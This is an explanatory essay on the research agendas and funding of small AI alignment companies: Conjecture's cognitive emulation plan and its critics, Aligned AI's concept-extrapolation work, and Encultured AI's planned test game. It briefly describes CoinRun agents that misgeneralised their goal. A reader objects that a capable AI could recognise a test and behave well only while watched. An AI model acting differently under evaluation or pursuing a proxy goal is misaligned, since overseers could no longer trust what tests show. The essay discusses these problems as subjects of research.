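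This hardly matters for invoices, because step 4 is a narrow yes-or-no question. A CoEm for designing experiments would be closer to what Conjecture needed for alignment research, but one of its steps would be something like "think of a good hypothesis", and nearly all the difficulty (and perhaps the danger) would be inside that step. Leahy and Alfour described a version of this problem in their 2024 roadmap, writing that developers who start from an existing language model can't know everything already in it, and that "reverse engineering seems hopeless".

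Other readers doubted that CoEm could compete. Conjecture itself had conceded that it was a slower route to AGI, and compared it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM's engineers built with a lot of specialised work. The later AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, was simpler in some ways and far stronger. One reader asked whether the plan was for lawmakers to ban everything else if CoEm couldn't keep up.

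Critics also questioned whether human-level AI would be safe. CoEms might run much faster than people and in thousands of copies, so a group of them might exceed the human range even if no single one did. Wei Dai pointed out that humans haven't learned to make their own institutions behave safely, citing the race between AI companies as an example. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, from April 2023, asked whether Conjecture was "just another horse entering the race" and suggested that other developers might copy a successful CoEm without its safety features.

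One commenter objected to the agenda shift itself, writing that the announcement "massively reduces my expectation for Conjecture's future value". The commenter argued that a small organisation does most good by producing parts that others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability and simulator work, whereas CoEm would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Another reader replied that a field with no working solution needs some long shots. Both had a point, but the first argument has held up better, because other researchers were still building on the sparse autoencoder report years later.

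### Verbalize, and the researchers who left

Conjecture released a transcription service called Verbalize in early 2023, around the same time as the proposal. Transcription has an obvious market but little to do with cognitive emulation. People can't explain how they recognise speech, so transcription is a poor candidate for breaking into readable steps. Verbalize makes more sense as a way to fund research, which is what the founders had wanted products to do in 2022.

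By June 2023 several important researchers had left Conjecture. Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, two of the three researchers behind the sparse autoencoder report, joined the founding team of Apollo Research, where they continued to work on interpretability.

In March 2023, a month after the CoEm proposal, Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, gave a talk at MIT on the obstacles to making AGI safe through mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a network. He argued that by default this research would probably do more harm than good. The talk suggests that money was not his only reason for moving on from interpretability, since he argued against the work on its merits to people who might have disagreed. But he gave it after the company had changed direction, so it is weaker evidence than a warning before the change would have been.

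In the anniversary post, Leahy wrote that the first ideas behind CoEm had begun to form in the late summer of 2022. If he remembered correctly, they came before the collapse of FTX that November, but around the time Conjecture was showing its plans to possible funders. He said the company had tried interpretability, simulators and several other approaches, and had found CoEm "after many months of dead ends". He gave this explanation after the fact, but the company had said much the same about its results in November 2022.

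### "The AI businesses actually want to buy"

From July 2023, Conjecture made the case for safety and for buying its products in the same documents. *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* warned that transformative AI might arrive within a decade and that nobody knew how to make it safe. It also promised that CoEm systems would "slot into personal and business workflows with ease". Conjecture supported both cases by arguing that people could understand how a CoEm system worked, correct it and rely on it.

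Leahy put this more bluntly in February 2024, when he announced that the company was "all in on CoEm" and was already working with its first enterprise customers. "CoEm is the AI businesses actually want to buy," he wrote. He thought companies wanted a system that followed instructions exactly, not "a quirky brain in a jar with a personality disorder". He was not surprised that the solution to reliability was also what the market wanted.

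Conjecture no longer needed the separate product teams that Leahy had promised in 2022, because its product was also its research. The two no longer competed for staff. But it became much harder to notice research drifting from safety toward customers' needs, because an engineer who spent six months on a customer's invoices would still officially be working on the safety agenda.

The two purposes overlap. A record of every step helps an accountant find a mistake, and it would also help a researcher understand why a powerful system did something odd. But the purposes conflict when the customer wants to save money. In the invoice example, the slow and expensive part is step 6, where somebody has to approve each payment. A customer who has seen 5,000 correct payments will want to remove that step, and then to have the system negotiate with suppliers too. The customer would see both changes as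 improvements, but each loosens a limit that was supposed to make CoEm safe. Conjecture could refuse to make them, but it would have to turn down requests from paying customers.

### What the numbers suggest about sales

Leahy named no customers in his post and gave no revenue figures. He put the staff at 20, up from seven at the start. The company's anonymous critics had counted at least 22 in 2023, so Conjecture seems to have stopped growing at about the time it found its first business customers. Investors hope to see growth at that stage, although a founder might reasonably have kept the team small to save money.

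Conjecture's 2024 accounts show a £4.8 million fall in cash, which suggests a burn rate of roughly £400,000 a month. With a staff of 20, that would be £240,000 per person over the year, a little more than at the invented company in the first section. The real burn rate was higher if Conjecture also raised new money in 2024, and lower if it used some of the cash to repay debts. Either way, sales probably didn't come close to covering costs.

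On its undated product page, Conjecture offered to build "bespoke solutions" for "select enterprise partners" and sought new partners for a product called Tactics. Bespoke work can bring in good money, but each new customer needs more of the engineers' time, so a firm of 20 can do only a few such projects at once. That makes it closer to a consultancy than to the kind of company whose returns cover a venture investor's losses on nine failures.

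### The roadmap of December 2024

By the end of 2024, Leahy and Alfour had given Conjecture's work a new name, "cognitive software", in a five-phase roadmap. They complained that developers had no scientific way to find out why an AI system failed, and could only change the prompt or add more data and try again. They wanted to treat AI as a software problem, with parts that engineers could test one by one.

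The first was Tactics, a platform for programmers building applications on language models. A "tactic" was a short program, and the simplest was a single line that asked a model for a random fluffy mammal. Tactics put each program online for other software to use, and handled databases and logins. It grew out of Conjecture's own frustrations. Leahy and Alfour wrote that poor infrastructure had slowed the company more than any shortage of research ideas, and that staff building a writing assistant or an internal search engine kept getting stuck on database connections.

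For the second phase, Conjecture was designing CTAC, a programming language somewhere between ordinary code and a written prompt. The founders took the idea from Ltac, a language for the proof-checking program Coq. Ltac has a command that tries one way of proving something and undoes the attempt if it fails. Conjecture wanted similar commands for AI, including one to stop a program and call a human if the recent steps looked wrong. An early version could be tried on Tactics, but Leahy and Alfour said it was still "far, far from feature complete".

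The third phase was about adding more tasks without losing track of them. The founders borrowed from Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing small pieces of code and saving them for later. People can read such code, so they can see what the system has learned. But Voyager's library became messy, starting with sensible skills like making a chest and ending up with clumsy ones such as a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. Conjecture hoped that human review and good engineering would prevent this.

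The fourth phase was the most interesting scientifically. Leahy and Alfour wanted to teach a model one piece of knowledge at a time, check what else it had learned from the lesson, and undo the lesson if necessary. Ideally they would start with an "empty language model", trained on patterns but not on facts. This might have answered the objection that every block in a CoEm still contains a black box. But it was too expensive, and the founders invited anyone interested to fund it. They worked on fine-tuning existing models instead, and said they had made significant progress but that the work was unlikely to reach customers soon.

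Cognitive emulation was the fifth and last phase. In February Leahy had written that the company had never been so certain of its path. In December he and Alfour introduced CoEm by saying it was "worth speculating a bit further", and left the details for later. They had not dropped the safety plan, since they said that the phases overlapped and that they had already done a fair amount of work on the last two. But they put the parts that somebody might soon pay for ahead of the parts that made Conjecture an alignment company, which would come later if there was money.

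The roadmap is also rude about the AI industry. Leahy and Alfour compared the spread of low-quality AI content to a tumour, which also grows quickly while ruining everything around it, and added, "Sounds like a great VC investment if you ask me!!" The founders could write like this about their own backers partly because they had kept control of the company, though it probably didn't help them raise more money.

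### Campaigning, which nobody would buy

All this time Leahy was campaigning against developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also warned that if people built systems more capable than themselves and failed to control them, "the future belongs to them, not us", before speaking at the first international AI Safety Summit that November.

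Leahy and Alfour also criticised people who wanted AGI development to stop but publicly asked for something milder because they thought a halt was unrealistic. The two founders had heard this from politicians, AI safety researchers, investors and business contacts. Founders who only wanted to sell software would probably not have raised the issue.

In late 2024 the two of them published *The Compendium*, a long statement of why they expected the race to AGI to end in catastrophe and what people should do to prevent it. They wrote it with Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi, who had run the Refine incubator. Miotti had worked on policy at Conjecture before founding ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* argues for prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI. Leahy advised the group and had worked with it since 2023 to persuade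 governments to pause AGI development.

No customer paid for the campaigning, but the technical plan depended on it. Leahy and Alfour wrote that their roadmap assumed humanity would make "the sensible choice to not go straight for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and referred readers to *A Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals from ControlAI, for how that might happen. This more or less answers the reader who asked in 2023 whether lawmakers would have to ban the competition. CoEm was slower than ordinary AI development, so it could make the world safer only if somebody stopped the faster development.

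Conjecture's founders more likely believed what they said about superintelligence than used it to lobby against their rivals. They had said it for years, with little commercial benefit and some risk of annoying their funders. A ban on superintelligence would have left businesses free to buy the ordinary chatbots and agents that competed with CoEm in the office, and Tactics itself ran on other companies' language models.

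### The close

In March 2026, four years after co-founding Conjecture, Leahy announced in a retrospective that the project was ending. He became US Director of ControlAI, whose main aim is a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have since introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the first American bill to propose such a ban.

Leahy could have looked for a donor or a university to support cognitive emulation without customers, but he went into politics instead. He may have come to think that a technical plan was useless while other companies were free to build superintelligence, or nobody may have wanted to pay for CoEm any longer. The roadmap supports the first explanation, since it already said in 2024 that Conjecture's engineering would only help if governments acted. The accounts are also consistent with the second.

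## Did money change Conjecture's agenda? The critics and the replies

People were arguing about what money would do to Conjecture's research nearly three years before the company closed. In June 2023 two anonymous critics, writing as Omega, published an assessment of Conjecture on two discussion forums. One was a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They said signing their names would be professionally unwise, and warned readers not to assume they were unbiased.

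GreaterWrong's *conjecture org*, an index of forum posts about the company, dates Omega's critique to 12 June and gives it 12 points from 121 votes, so votes for and against nearly cancelled out. Some of the criticism concerned private conduct that outsiders can't check. The criticism about money was stronger, and it was mostly a forecast. Omega expected pressure from investors to come later, and didn't claim that they had already pushed Conjecture into cognitive emulation.

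### How the critics expected money to bend the research

Omega doubted that Conjecture could both raise money quickly and stay free to expand alignment research, as its founders hoped to do. Investors put in more money when results impress them, and they often want voting shares and board seats in return. As far as the critics knew, many of Conjecture's backers had little interest in alignment, so the company would need a path to profit before it could raise much more.

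A successful product could also cause trouble. If Conjecture built something popular on its own language model, a competitor could copy the idea and improve on it with a stronger model rented from OpenAI. To keep up, Conjecture would have to either train an equally strong model, joining the race it had promised not to lead, or rent one, helping to pay for its rivals' research. Omega also thought that any visible success with language models would attract more investment to the industry.

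They allowed that some products might avoid this problem, such as those that were hard to build or worked well enough with a small model. They didn't think Verbalize, the transcription service, was such a product. It already had several competitors and seemed to them no better than free models such as Whisper, though they knew of no detailed comparison.

This argument would apply even if investors weren't greedy and the founder held every vote, because customers can leave for a better product whatever the founder believes.

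The critics also saw a precedent in the collective EleutherAI. The company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing power, then used the collective's models to sell a commercial service. Omega guessed that a wish to please sponsors might help explain why EleutherAI had produced little alignment research of its own. Omega had no direct evidence for this and acknowledged that other researchers had used EleutherAI's models for valuable safety work.

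### Twenty-two people and no promising direction

Omega thought Conjecture had hired too many people before finding a promising line of research. By their count, it had grown from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22. They believed its leaders reasoned that the results were good for such a young company, and that a bigger team could test more ideas.

The critics disagreed with both parts. They rated the work of Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment lab that had also hired mostly inexperienced people, well above Conjecture's. They also argued that a large team finds it harder to change direction, because managing it takes more time and people defend their pet projects. An ordinary start-up can find out whether customers want its product, but alignment researchers get much weaker signals about whether their approach is working. Omega advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff for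 now, to keep its product and policy teams lean, and perhaps to shrink.

Omega estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products, which would be seven people out of 22, compared with five at the invented company in the first section. The other 15 would need about 35 months to do as much research as all 22 could do in 24 months without any sales. To last that long on $10 million, the company would need sales of about $1.6 million a year from the first day. Omega didn't think Verbalize had seen any commercial success yet, though it had been released only a few months earlier. If Omega's estimate was right, products were probably taking up more research time at Conjecture in 2023 than their sales funded, although a working product might still have helped the company raise money.

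### A proposal to take away the founders' votes

The critics understood that venture capitalists owned around a third of Conjecture and that the founders controlled most of the voting shares. The point about voting shares matches what Leahy said in 2022. Omega considered this arrangement worse than OpenAI's at the time, when a non-profit controlled OpenAI and investors' profits were capped.

They proposed a remedy called "springing governance". Conjecture would choose a trigger in advance, such as signs that AGI was imminent or total investment passing a certain amount. Once that happened, a board of outside advisers would take control of the voting shares. The founders and investors would keep their financial stake but lose control of the company.

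One commenter asked why this would make the company more robust, and pointed out that Conjecture at least had a written policy for keeping dangerous research secret. Omega replied that the policy had no legal force, since Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. Omega was right about the policy but didn't really answer the question about the board.

An independent board would offer some protection against founders who changed their minds once the company became powerful, but much less against the pressure the critics had just described, because outside advisers would have to pay the same salaries from the same funds. The trigger would also be hard to define. Conjecture published a post called *AGI in sight* in February 2023, according to GreaterWrong, so its founders might have argued that AGI was already close enough. A trigger based on investment might never have been met, since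 Conjecture stayed small.

### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's executives said they would respond to the "hit piece" in detail only if the critics rewrote it. They complained that Omega had criticised outdated strategies and referred to private conversations too vaguely for anyone to answer. They offered to debate any part of their strategy in public.

Conjecture also agreed that its research output "has been weak", and noted that it had already written this. The two sides therefore largely agreed about the quality of the first year's work, but disagreed about how much it mattered. Omega thought a company's record was one of the best guides to its future. Conjecture thought the critics should have engaged with cognitive emulation, which its staff were working on by then. The critics answered that Conjecture had released very little information about it.

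Omega had worried that investors would turn Conjecture into another competitor in the AI race. Conjecture's executives replied that they believed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic "are building superintelligence because they want to," not because of investors or markets. The executives said that anyone who wanted to slow the race should campaign for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the companies trying to build it.

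If Conjecture was right, founders' beliefs matter more than their investors' demands, and a company whose founders don't want to build superintelligence is fairly safe from drifting into it. But Conjecture also quoted a pitch to investors in which, by Conjecture's account, Anthropic said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Anthropic's founders may have wanted to build powerful models all along, but they still needed investors to pay for them, and a promise of an unbeatable lead appeals to investors. A founder with a less profitable ambition would have a harder time raising money, even if no investor told the founder what to do.

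Omega said they shared some of Conjecture's concerns about the large developers but were still concerned about Conjecture. They softened the tone of the piece and made several changes without rewriting it.

### Did the investors share the mission?

In the comments, Marius, who had never worked at Conjecture and had some doubts about cognitive emulation, asked how Omega knew that the investors didn't care about safety, and whether Omega had talked to any of them. Marius hadn't either, but had asked current and former staff, who said Leahy had been very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Marius also argued that individuals investing their own money often care about more than returns, and thought that everyone who invested understood what they were investing in.

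Another commenter, Rohin, thought it reasonable to assume that venture capitalists want profit unless there is evidence otherwise. Rohin also thought that if Marius's contacts disagreed with Omega's, somebody was probably wrong, but saw no strong reason to think it was Omega.

Omega then said that several confidential sources had told them Conjecture described itself to venture capitalists as much more focused on products than it did to donors in effective altruism. According to Omega, some of these sources had spoken to the investors and others to Conjecture's leaders. Omega said they weren't accusing Conjecture of hiding its interest in safety. They also mentioned that Nat Friedman, one of the named investors, had expressed scepticism about AI safety and strongly supported open-source software, which seemed at odds with Conjecture's secrecy. Marius had further information but couldn't share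 it.

Nobody has confirmed the allegation about different pitches, and both accounts could be true, since a founder can tell an investor about the danger of extinction and then spend most of the meeting on products. Conjecture had publicly said it would do both. Marius's point about individuals is also fair, because most of the investors Conjecture named in 2022 were people who had made money in technology, and someone investing their own money doesn't have to explain a loss to anyone else.

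Conjecture's existing investors couldn't outvote the founders, so the company's future depended more on whoever it would ask for money next. Neither side could have interviewed those people in June 2023. Rohin eventually called both Marius's and Omega's positions on the investors reasonable, but neither Marius nor Omega changed position.

### Judging exploratory research by its early results

Marius also objected to judging Conjecture by its output so far. The company was trying many risky ideas in the hope that one would succeed, and when you work this way "you don't find a lot until you hit". Marius thought critics should look at how the researchers worked, and that Conjecture had reacted sensibly to its early disappointments by running shorter projects. If funders punished every team without quick results, researchers would stick to small, safe questions.

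Rohin asked how anyone was supposed to decide what to fund in that case, since a team can't expect money just because it says its approach is risky. Omega agreed, and thought $10 million and about twenty staff was a lot to devote to speculation.

Some simple arithmetic (with invented numbers) helps here. Suppose a good team has a 5% chance of a breakthrough with each project and a weak team has a 1% chance. After ten projects, the chance of having found nothing is

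good team: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60
weak team: 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a funder initially thinks the team is equally likely to be good or weak, ten failures should raise the probability that it's weak only from 50% to about 60%, and 40 failures should raise it to about 84%. So Marius was right that early failures are weak evidence, and Rohin was right that they are still evidence. A company with two years' money may have to decide after ten projects, even if a patient donor could wait for 40.

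They also disagreed about what Conjecture had achieved. Omega compared it to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose theory team had only three people, including its experienced founder, Paul Christiano. Marius answered that only about eight people had worked on Conjecture's public research, so the difference in size was smaller than it looked. Marius also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's interpretability posts, including the one on sparse autoencoders. Omega said that this improved their opinion of the work but that the cost of all the failed projects should count too.

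A more critical commenter, who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI, thought only a few posts were as good as expected. The commenter also said that the core idea of *Simulators* dated from mid-2021 at the latest, before the company was founded.

Marius's view of the sparse autoencoder work has held up, which makes the agenda shift look like a bigger loss. Conjecture may already have had its major research success by December 2022, and it moved on within three months.

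Marius was the only person in this discussion who clearly changed their mind. Marius had written that Omega needed extremely strong evidence to publicly advise people against working at Conjecture. Rohin pointed out that people recommend employers all the time with hardly any evidence, and saw no reason to hold warnings to a higher standard. Marius agreed and decided that the warning had been appropriate, although Omega should have worded it differently. Omega in turn replaced their advice not to work at Conjecture with a milder statement that most other AI safety organisations were better places to work.

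### What the order of events supports

Omega reported the failed funding round and believed that Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 mainly because it couldn't raise enough money to expand. Neither point explains why Conjecture chose cognitive emulation in particular.

Leahy wrote in Conjecture's anniversary post that the first ideas for the new agenda dated from late summer 2022. If he is right, the collapse of FTX can't have inspired them, which weakens the simple story that Conjecture lost a funder and then invented a product.

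Having an idea early doesn't show that money played no part in choosing it, because companies have many ideas and most never become the main plan. Leahy described Conjecture's early ideas as "proto ideas" that needed much more work, and in November 2022 the company was planning a different single agenda. Its leaders must have settled on cognitive emulation in the next three months, after saying publicly that money was limited.

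Leahy also wrote that Conjecture needed another year of work before it was sure cognitive emulation was the right direction. So the company was still about a year from being sure when it called cognitive emulation its primary research direction in February 2023. A richer company could have kept the interpretability team going during that year.

There are also ordinary reasons to be careful with Leahy's date. He gave it about 18 months afterwards, in a post that also sought business customers, and a story in which the safety idea came before the sales pitch suited that purpose. He may well have remembered correctly, but people tend to trace a successful idea back to earlier conversations that seemed unimportant at the time.

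Conjecture's discussions with possible funders in August 2022, the same weeks as Leahy's first ideas, would probably be better evidence. In its reply to Omega, Conjecture said it would be happy to publish them if the other participants agreed, and Omega encouraged it to do so. If something like cognitive emulation came up in those discussions, they would support Leahy's account. If they covered only interpretability and simulators, the new plan was at most a side interest when Conjecture was asking for money.

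A rough calculation suggests that Conjecture wasn't about to run out of money when it announced the change. Suppose it started with $10 million, grew steadily from seven people to 22 over its first year, and spent as much per person as the invented company. It would have spent about $3.3 million by February 2023, and the remaining $6.7 million would have paid for 22 people for another 16 months. The founders would have had about ten months before they needed to start raising money again. Conjecture's real costs may have been higher, which would have left it less time.

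Conjecture's three initial directions were language models, interpretability and the philosophy of alignment, according to the Alignment Forum's *Conjecture (org)*. None had an obvious buyer in 2022, and by the middle of 2023 the company had largely moved on from all of them. A shortage of money could explain this. Poor results could explain the end of the philosophical work and *Simulators* equally well, but they don't explain why Conjecture moved away from sparse autoencoders so soon after a promising result.

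Staff departures are weaker evidence of whether money changed the agenda. *Simulators* was written by people who left in late 2022, before the new agenda became public, but Omega said that many of the interpretability researchers left after the change. A commenter reported in June 2023 that Beren Millidge had recently left too, which would mean that all three people who wrote the sparse autoencoder report had gone. Most of these people seem to have left because the agenda changed, or at least after it did.

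Conjecture may also have changed its agenda because its view of the risk had changed. It published *AGI in sight* on 18 February 2023, a week before the cognitive emulation proposal, and a company that expects AGI soon has good reason to drop slow research. But according to Leahy, the new plan had been developing for about six months by then, so the post may only have explained a decision Conjecture's leaders had already made.

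Money also can't explain why the founders chose a difficult plan. If they had only wanted revenue, they could have sold evaluations or human-labelled data to the big developers, or assigned all their staff to transcription. Instead, they chose a slower approach and continued their unpaid campaign against superintelligence.

Most likely, disappointing results made the founders want a new approach, and a shortage of money meant they could afford only one. They probably chose cognitive emulation partly because they hoped to sell it. This last part is a guess, though it fits the way the company promoted the plan from July 2023.

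### Which forecasts came true

Omega made their predictions early enough for events to test them:

| What Omega expected in June 2023 | What had happened by 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture would hit a wall with its products | Sales probably never came close to covering costs, and the company closed | Probably right |
| It would then turn to scaling up language models | It built software around existing models and campaigned for limits on AI | Wrong |
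| To compete, it would have to train leading models or use its rivals' | Tactics, its platform for programmers, ran on other companies' models | Right |
| Competitors would copy a promising product | It had no clear commercial hit to copy | Untested |
| It would want major changes of direction within a few years | It put cognitive emulation last in its 2024 roadmap, then closed | Partly right |
| Investors would press it to find a path to profit | Products and research merged, but nobody has published what the investors asked for | Unknown |

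The failed forecast about language models mattered most, because it described how Conjecture was expected to do harm. Omega had called it likely, though they also thought Conjecture would add much less to the race than Anthropic.

The critics' best evidence is a line in Leahy's 2024 post, where he listed "built state of the art language models" among the things Conjecture did in its first two years. He gave no names, sizes or test results for the models. He may have meant small models that were good at narrow tasks, or work from 2022, before Omega made their forecast. Conjecture's design rules and its later work on existing models both suggest that it was not pursuing scaling.

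The founders deserve some credit for this, since they had said they didn't want to build superintelligence and they acted accordingly. But the temptation was easy to resist, because Conjecture was too small to pay for training a model that could compete with OpenAI's. Nobody knows whether it would have tried if an investor had offered it a billion dollars to do so.

Omega's warning about secrecy is harder to judge. Omega doubted that Conjecture would keep enforcing its policy if commercial pressure grew. In December 2024, while looking for users and funding, Conjecture's founders openly described much of the technical approach they had kept private in early 2023. They may have relaxed the policy because they needed the attention, or because they had concluded that the ideas weren't dangerous.

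Some of Omega's opponents also made forecasts. Nathan Helm-Burger thought that Conjecture needed more staff and money, the opposite of what the critics recommended. He expected that in about three years the leading AI companies would have powerful systems they couldn't trust, and might then come "knocking on Conjecture's door" to finish its research with their own resources. Conjecture announced that it was closing in March 2026, a few months before the three years were up, and there is no public sign that any of those companies had approached it.

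## Aligned AI and Encultured AI: two small companies and their products

Two smaller alignment companies introduced themselves in 2022, the year Conjecture opened, and both also planned to sell products. Aligned AI, in Oxford, tried to turn its founders' research into a product. Encultured AI, in California, set out to make a video game in which researchers could test AI systems, and later moved into healthcare.

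### Aligned AI and the lion in the desert

Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong launched Aligned AI in February 2022. It is a benefit corporation, according to the EA Forum's reference page *Aligned AI*. Gorman told Fortune (2023) that she met Armstrong at a talk he gave on why an AI that can learn only from people's behaviour will misjudge what they want.

When Gorman and Armstrong were doing research together, she used to ask him how anyone would get alignment methods into real AI systems. He would answer that DeepMind, OpenAI and the other big developers would build them in. "But what about everybody else?" Gorman would reply. They founded the company to reach everybody else. Sales were part of their safety plan from the beginning. They planned to spread alignment methods widely before anyone built AGI, starting with a paid service for the limited AI systems that ordinary businesses already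 used.

The founders thought one problem was holding up alignment research. They called it value extrapolation, meaning how an AI should apply values learned in one setting to another. In a question session in March 2022, Armstrong repeated their view that solving it was "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The company's later work used the broader term concept extrapolation, which means applying any learned concept correctly in situations unlike the training data.

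*What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* gives the company's first test case. Suppose you train an image classifier on photographs of lions and huskies, but all the lions are in the desert and all the huskies are in the snow. At least two rules fit the photographs:

| Photograph | Rule A: look at the animal | Rule B: look at the background |
|---|---|---|
| Lion on sand (in training) | Lion | Lion |
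| Husky on snow (in training) | Husky | Husky |
| Husky on sand (new) | Husky | Lion |
| Lion on snow (new) | Lion | Husky |

More training on the same kind of photograph won't help, because both rules classify all of those photographs correctly. Ordinary training tends to settle on whichever rule is easier to learn, and nobody can tell which one that was until the model is tested on a different kind of photograph, such as one of a husky on a beach.

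Aligned AI planned to keep every rule that fits the training data, then choose a safe one. When the husky on sand turns up, the two rules disagree, so the system can detect that the image is unlike its training data and ask a person. A single answer rules out one of the two. But real data leaves many such questions open. Ten independent either-or questions already allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and the right one has to be among those the system generated.

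### The CoinRun test

In 2023 the company tested its method on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character dodges monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. OpenAI researchers built the game in 2018 to test how well AI agents perform on levels they haven't seen before.

Di Langosco and colleagues had already found a version of the lion problem in this game (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents got 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level but often missed the coin. They had learned to go right, which had always earned the same points as getting the coin during training.

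Aligned AI's paper, *CoinRun* (2023), describes a standard agent that the company trained in the same way, on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The company's own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also started on levels with the coin at the right. It then trained on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any information about reward. The algorithm compared the new scenes with those that had and hadn't brought a reward in training, and arrived at two possible goals, R₀ and R₁. In effect, one was to get the coin and the other to reach the right-hand end. The researchers then gave ACE one extra bit of information, enough to choose between the two goals.

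They also tested a "prudent" version that never got the extra bit. It maximised the average of the two goals:

(R₀ + R₁) / 2

If each goal is worth 1 point, an agent that achieves only one of them scores ½, and an agent that achieves both scores 1. The prudent agent therefore has a reason to pursue both whenever the level allows it.

Kahn (2023) reported in a Fortune article about the company that ACE got the coin 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the best earlier software. ACE needed 50 examples of levels with the coin in a different place. The researchers also checked what the agent was trying to do. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin.

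ACE got the coin 72% of the time, which was progress on a real alignment problem but is less impressive than it sounds. The earlier software was only about 4% better than an agent acting at random, so even random play must get the coin more than half the time.

A developer who suspects that the coin's position might mislead the agent can also fix the problem more simply, by moving the coin during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and then varied the coin's position. An agent trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. ACE would be most useful when nobody thought of the problem in advance, or when labelling new examples costs too much.

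The 50 examples matter for the same reason. Kahn compared the problem to the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. By his account, its software had only learned to recognise pedestrians at crosswalks, and she was crossing somewhere else. A car can't make that mistake 50 times before learning to avoid it. Armstrong said ACE had made good progress with half as many examples, and that the company wanted to reduce the number to zero.

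### Did the product replace the research?

Gorman suggested selling ACE for use in robots, which could learn to pick up one cup in a simulator and then handle other cups in a real kitchen. She also suggested using it to moderate social media, since it had done well on a test of detecting toxic language. Armstrong thought it could show developers what goal their software had actually learned. The company had applied for a patent, but Kahn named no paying customers. In 2022 a reader had asked which AI systems the company could already align, roughly what it would charge, and whether it could align a language model with 20 billion parameters. Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman on LinkedIn.

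At least until late 2023, Aligned AI's product, ACE, came out of the company's research and didn't replace it. ACE finds several possible meanings of the training data and chooses carefully between them, which is what the founders said in February 2022 that they would do. Aligned AI had not changed its research agenda by then, so none of the four explanations for such a change (money, failed research, a new view of the risk, or departures) is needed.

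The company's research could still have drifted while its stated agenda stayed the same. One researcher who liked the general approach worried in 2022 that the immediate problems of customers' systems would distract the founders and slow their progress on problems specific to AGI. To count the work a success, Armstrong wanted theorems about how the algorithm worked inside, models of how it would behave in extreme situations, and determined attempts to break it that failed. He also imagined an AI that could successfully run a school from a list of human moral principles. A better score on CoinRun is far from any of that, though a small company has to start with something achievable.

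Few funding figures are public. Kahn reported that Aligned AI had recently raised $730,000 from angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies) at a valuation of $24 million, but did not name the investors. That sum is about 3% of the valuation and, at the costs of the invented company in the first section, would pay for roughly three people for a year. When a reader asked in 2022 who had funded the company and how much it had, Armstrong answered the reader's other questions but not that one. Nothing in the founders' statements or the order of events suggests that investors pushed the research in any direction.

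In November 2025 Aligned AI (2025) was still active on social media, where it posted about OpenAI's finances and promoted a podcast in which Gorman explained how technology companies keep their models opaque. These posts were commentary on the industry and don't show whether the company still had a product to sell as 2026 began.

### A video game for testing AI

Encultured AI changed direction much more visibly. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, founded it with Nick Hay. Critch also names Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds a lot of AI safety work, as a co-founder. Protocol Labs' *Encultured AI*, a page in a directory of technology companies, dates the founding to 2021. LessWrong's *Encultured AI (org)* describes the company as a for-profit public benefit corporation, the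 legal form that Apollo Research later chose.

In August 2022, Critch and Hay described the game in *Announcing Encultured AI*. They wanted a world where many people would have fun in different ways, and where researchers could introduce experimental AI systems and see what happened. An AI might wreck things that players had built, or slowly change the game's culture in ways the players disliked. The founders argued that an AI that spoiled the game for everyone probably shouldn't run on its own in the real world either. They hoped eventually to challenge the leading AI developers to have their systems "play this game in a way that humans end up endorsing".

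The business case was that players pay for what they enjoy, so the company could make money by getting better at what it wanted to study. Conjecture later made a similar argument when it combined safety and sales in a single agenda. Critch and Hay were more modest, and said that neither the company nor its game would be enough to make the world safe.

A week before the announcement, Encultured AI compared agriculture, social media, education, therapy, healthcare and video games as possible businesses. It wanted a service that many people would use, that would produce good data about human values, and that wouldn't alarm rival governments. The company nearly chose healthcare, but privacy law made medical data hard to use. Its research plans already included biology. *Encultured AI Pre-planning, Part 1* discusses experiments in which opening and closing the junctions between cells made cancerous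 cells behave normally without changing their genes.

Readers liked the founders' aims but were less confident that they would succeed. One, who had been on several amateur game teams that failed, complained that the announcement didn't say what players would do. This reader saw about an 80% chance that the founders would be shocked by the difficulty and "give up within a year", and advised them to build AI for existing studios instead. The prediction was partly unfair, because the team included a developer who had worked on Unreal Tournament at Epic Games and then spent 12 years at Valve. The reader conceded this but still had no idea what the game was about.

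Another objection would apply even if the game were a hit. A capable AI could work out that it was in a game, especially with thousands of strangers talking around it, and behave well only during the test. Limiting the players to a few experts would make this less likely but would also produce much less data. One reader asked whether lessons from behaviour in a game would apply to much more powerful systems. The founders' plan didn't deal with this.

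### Why Encultured left the game

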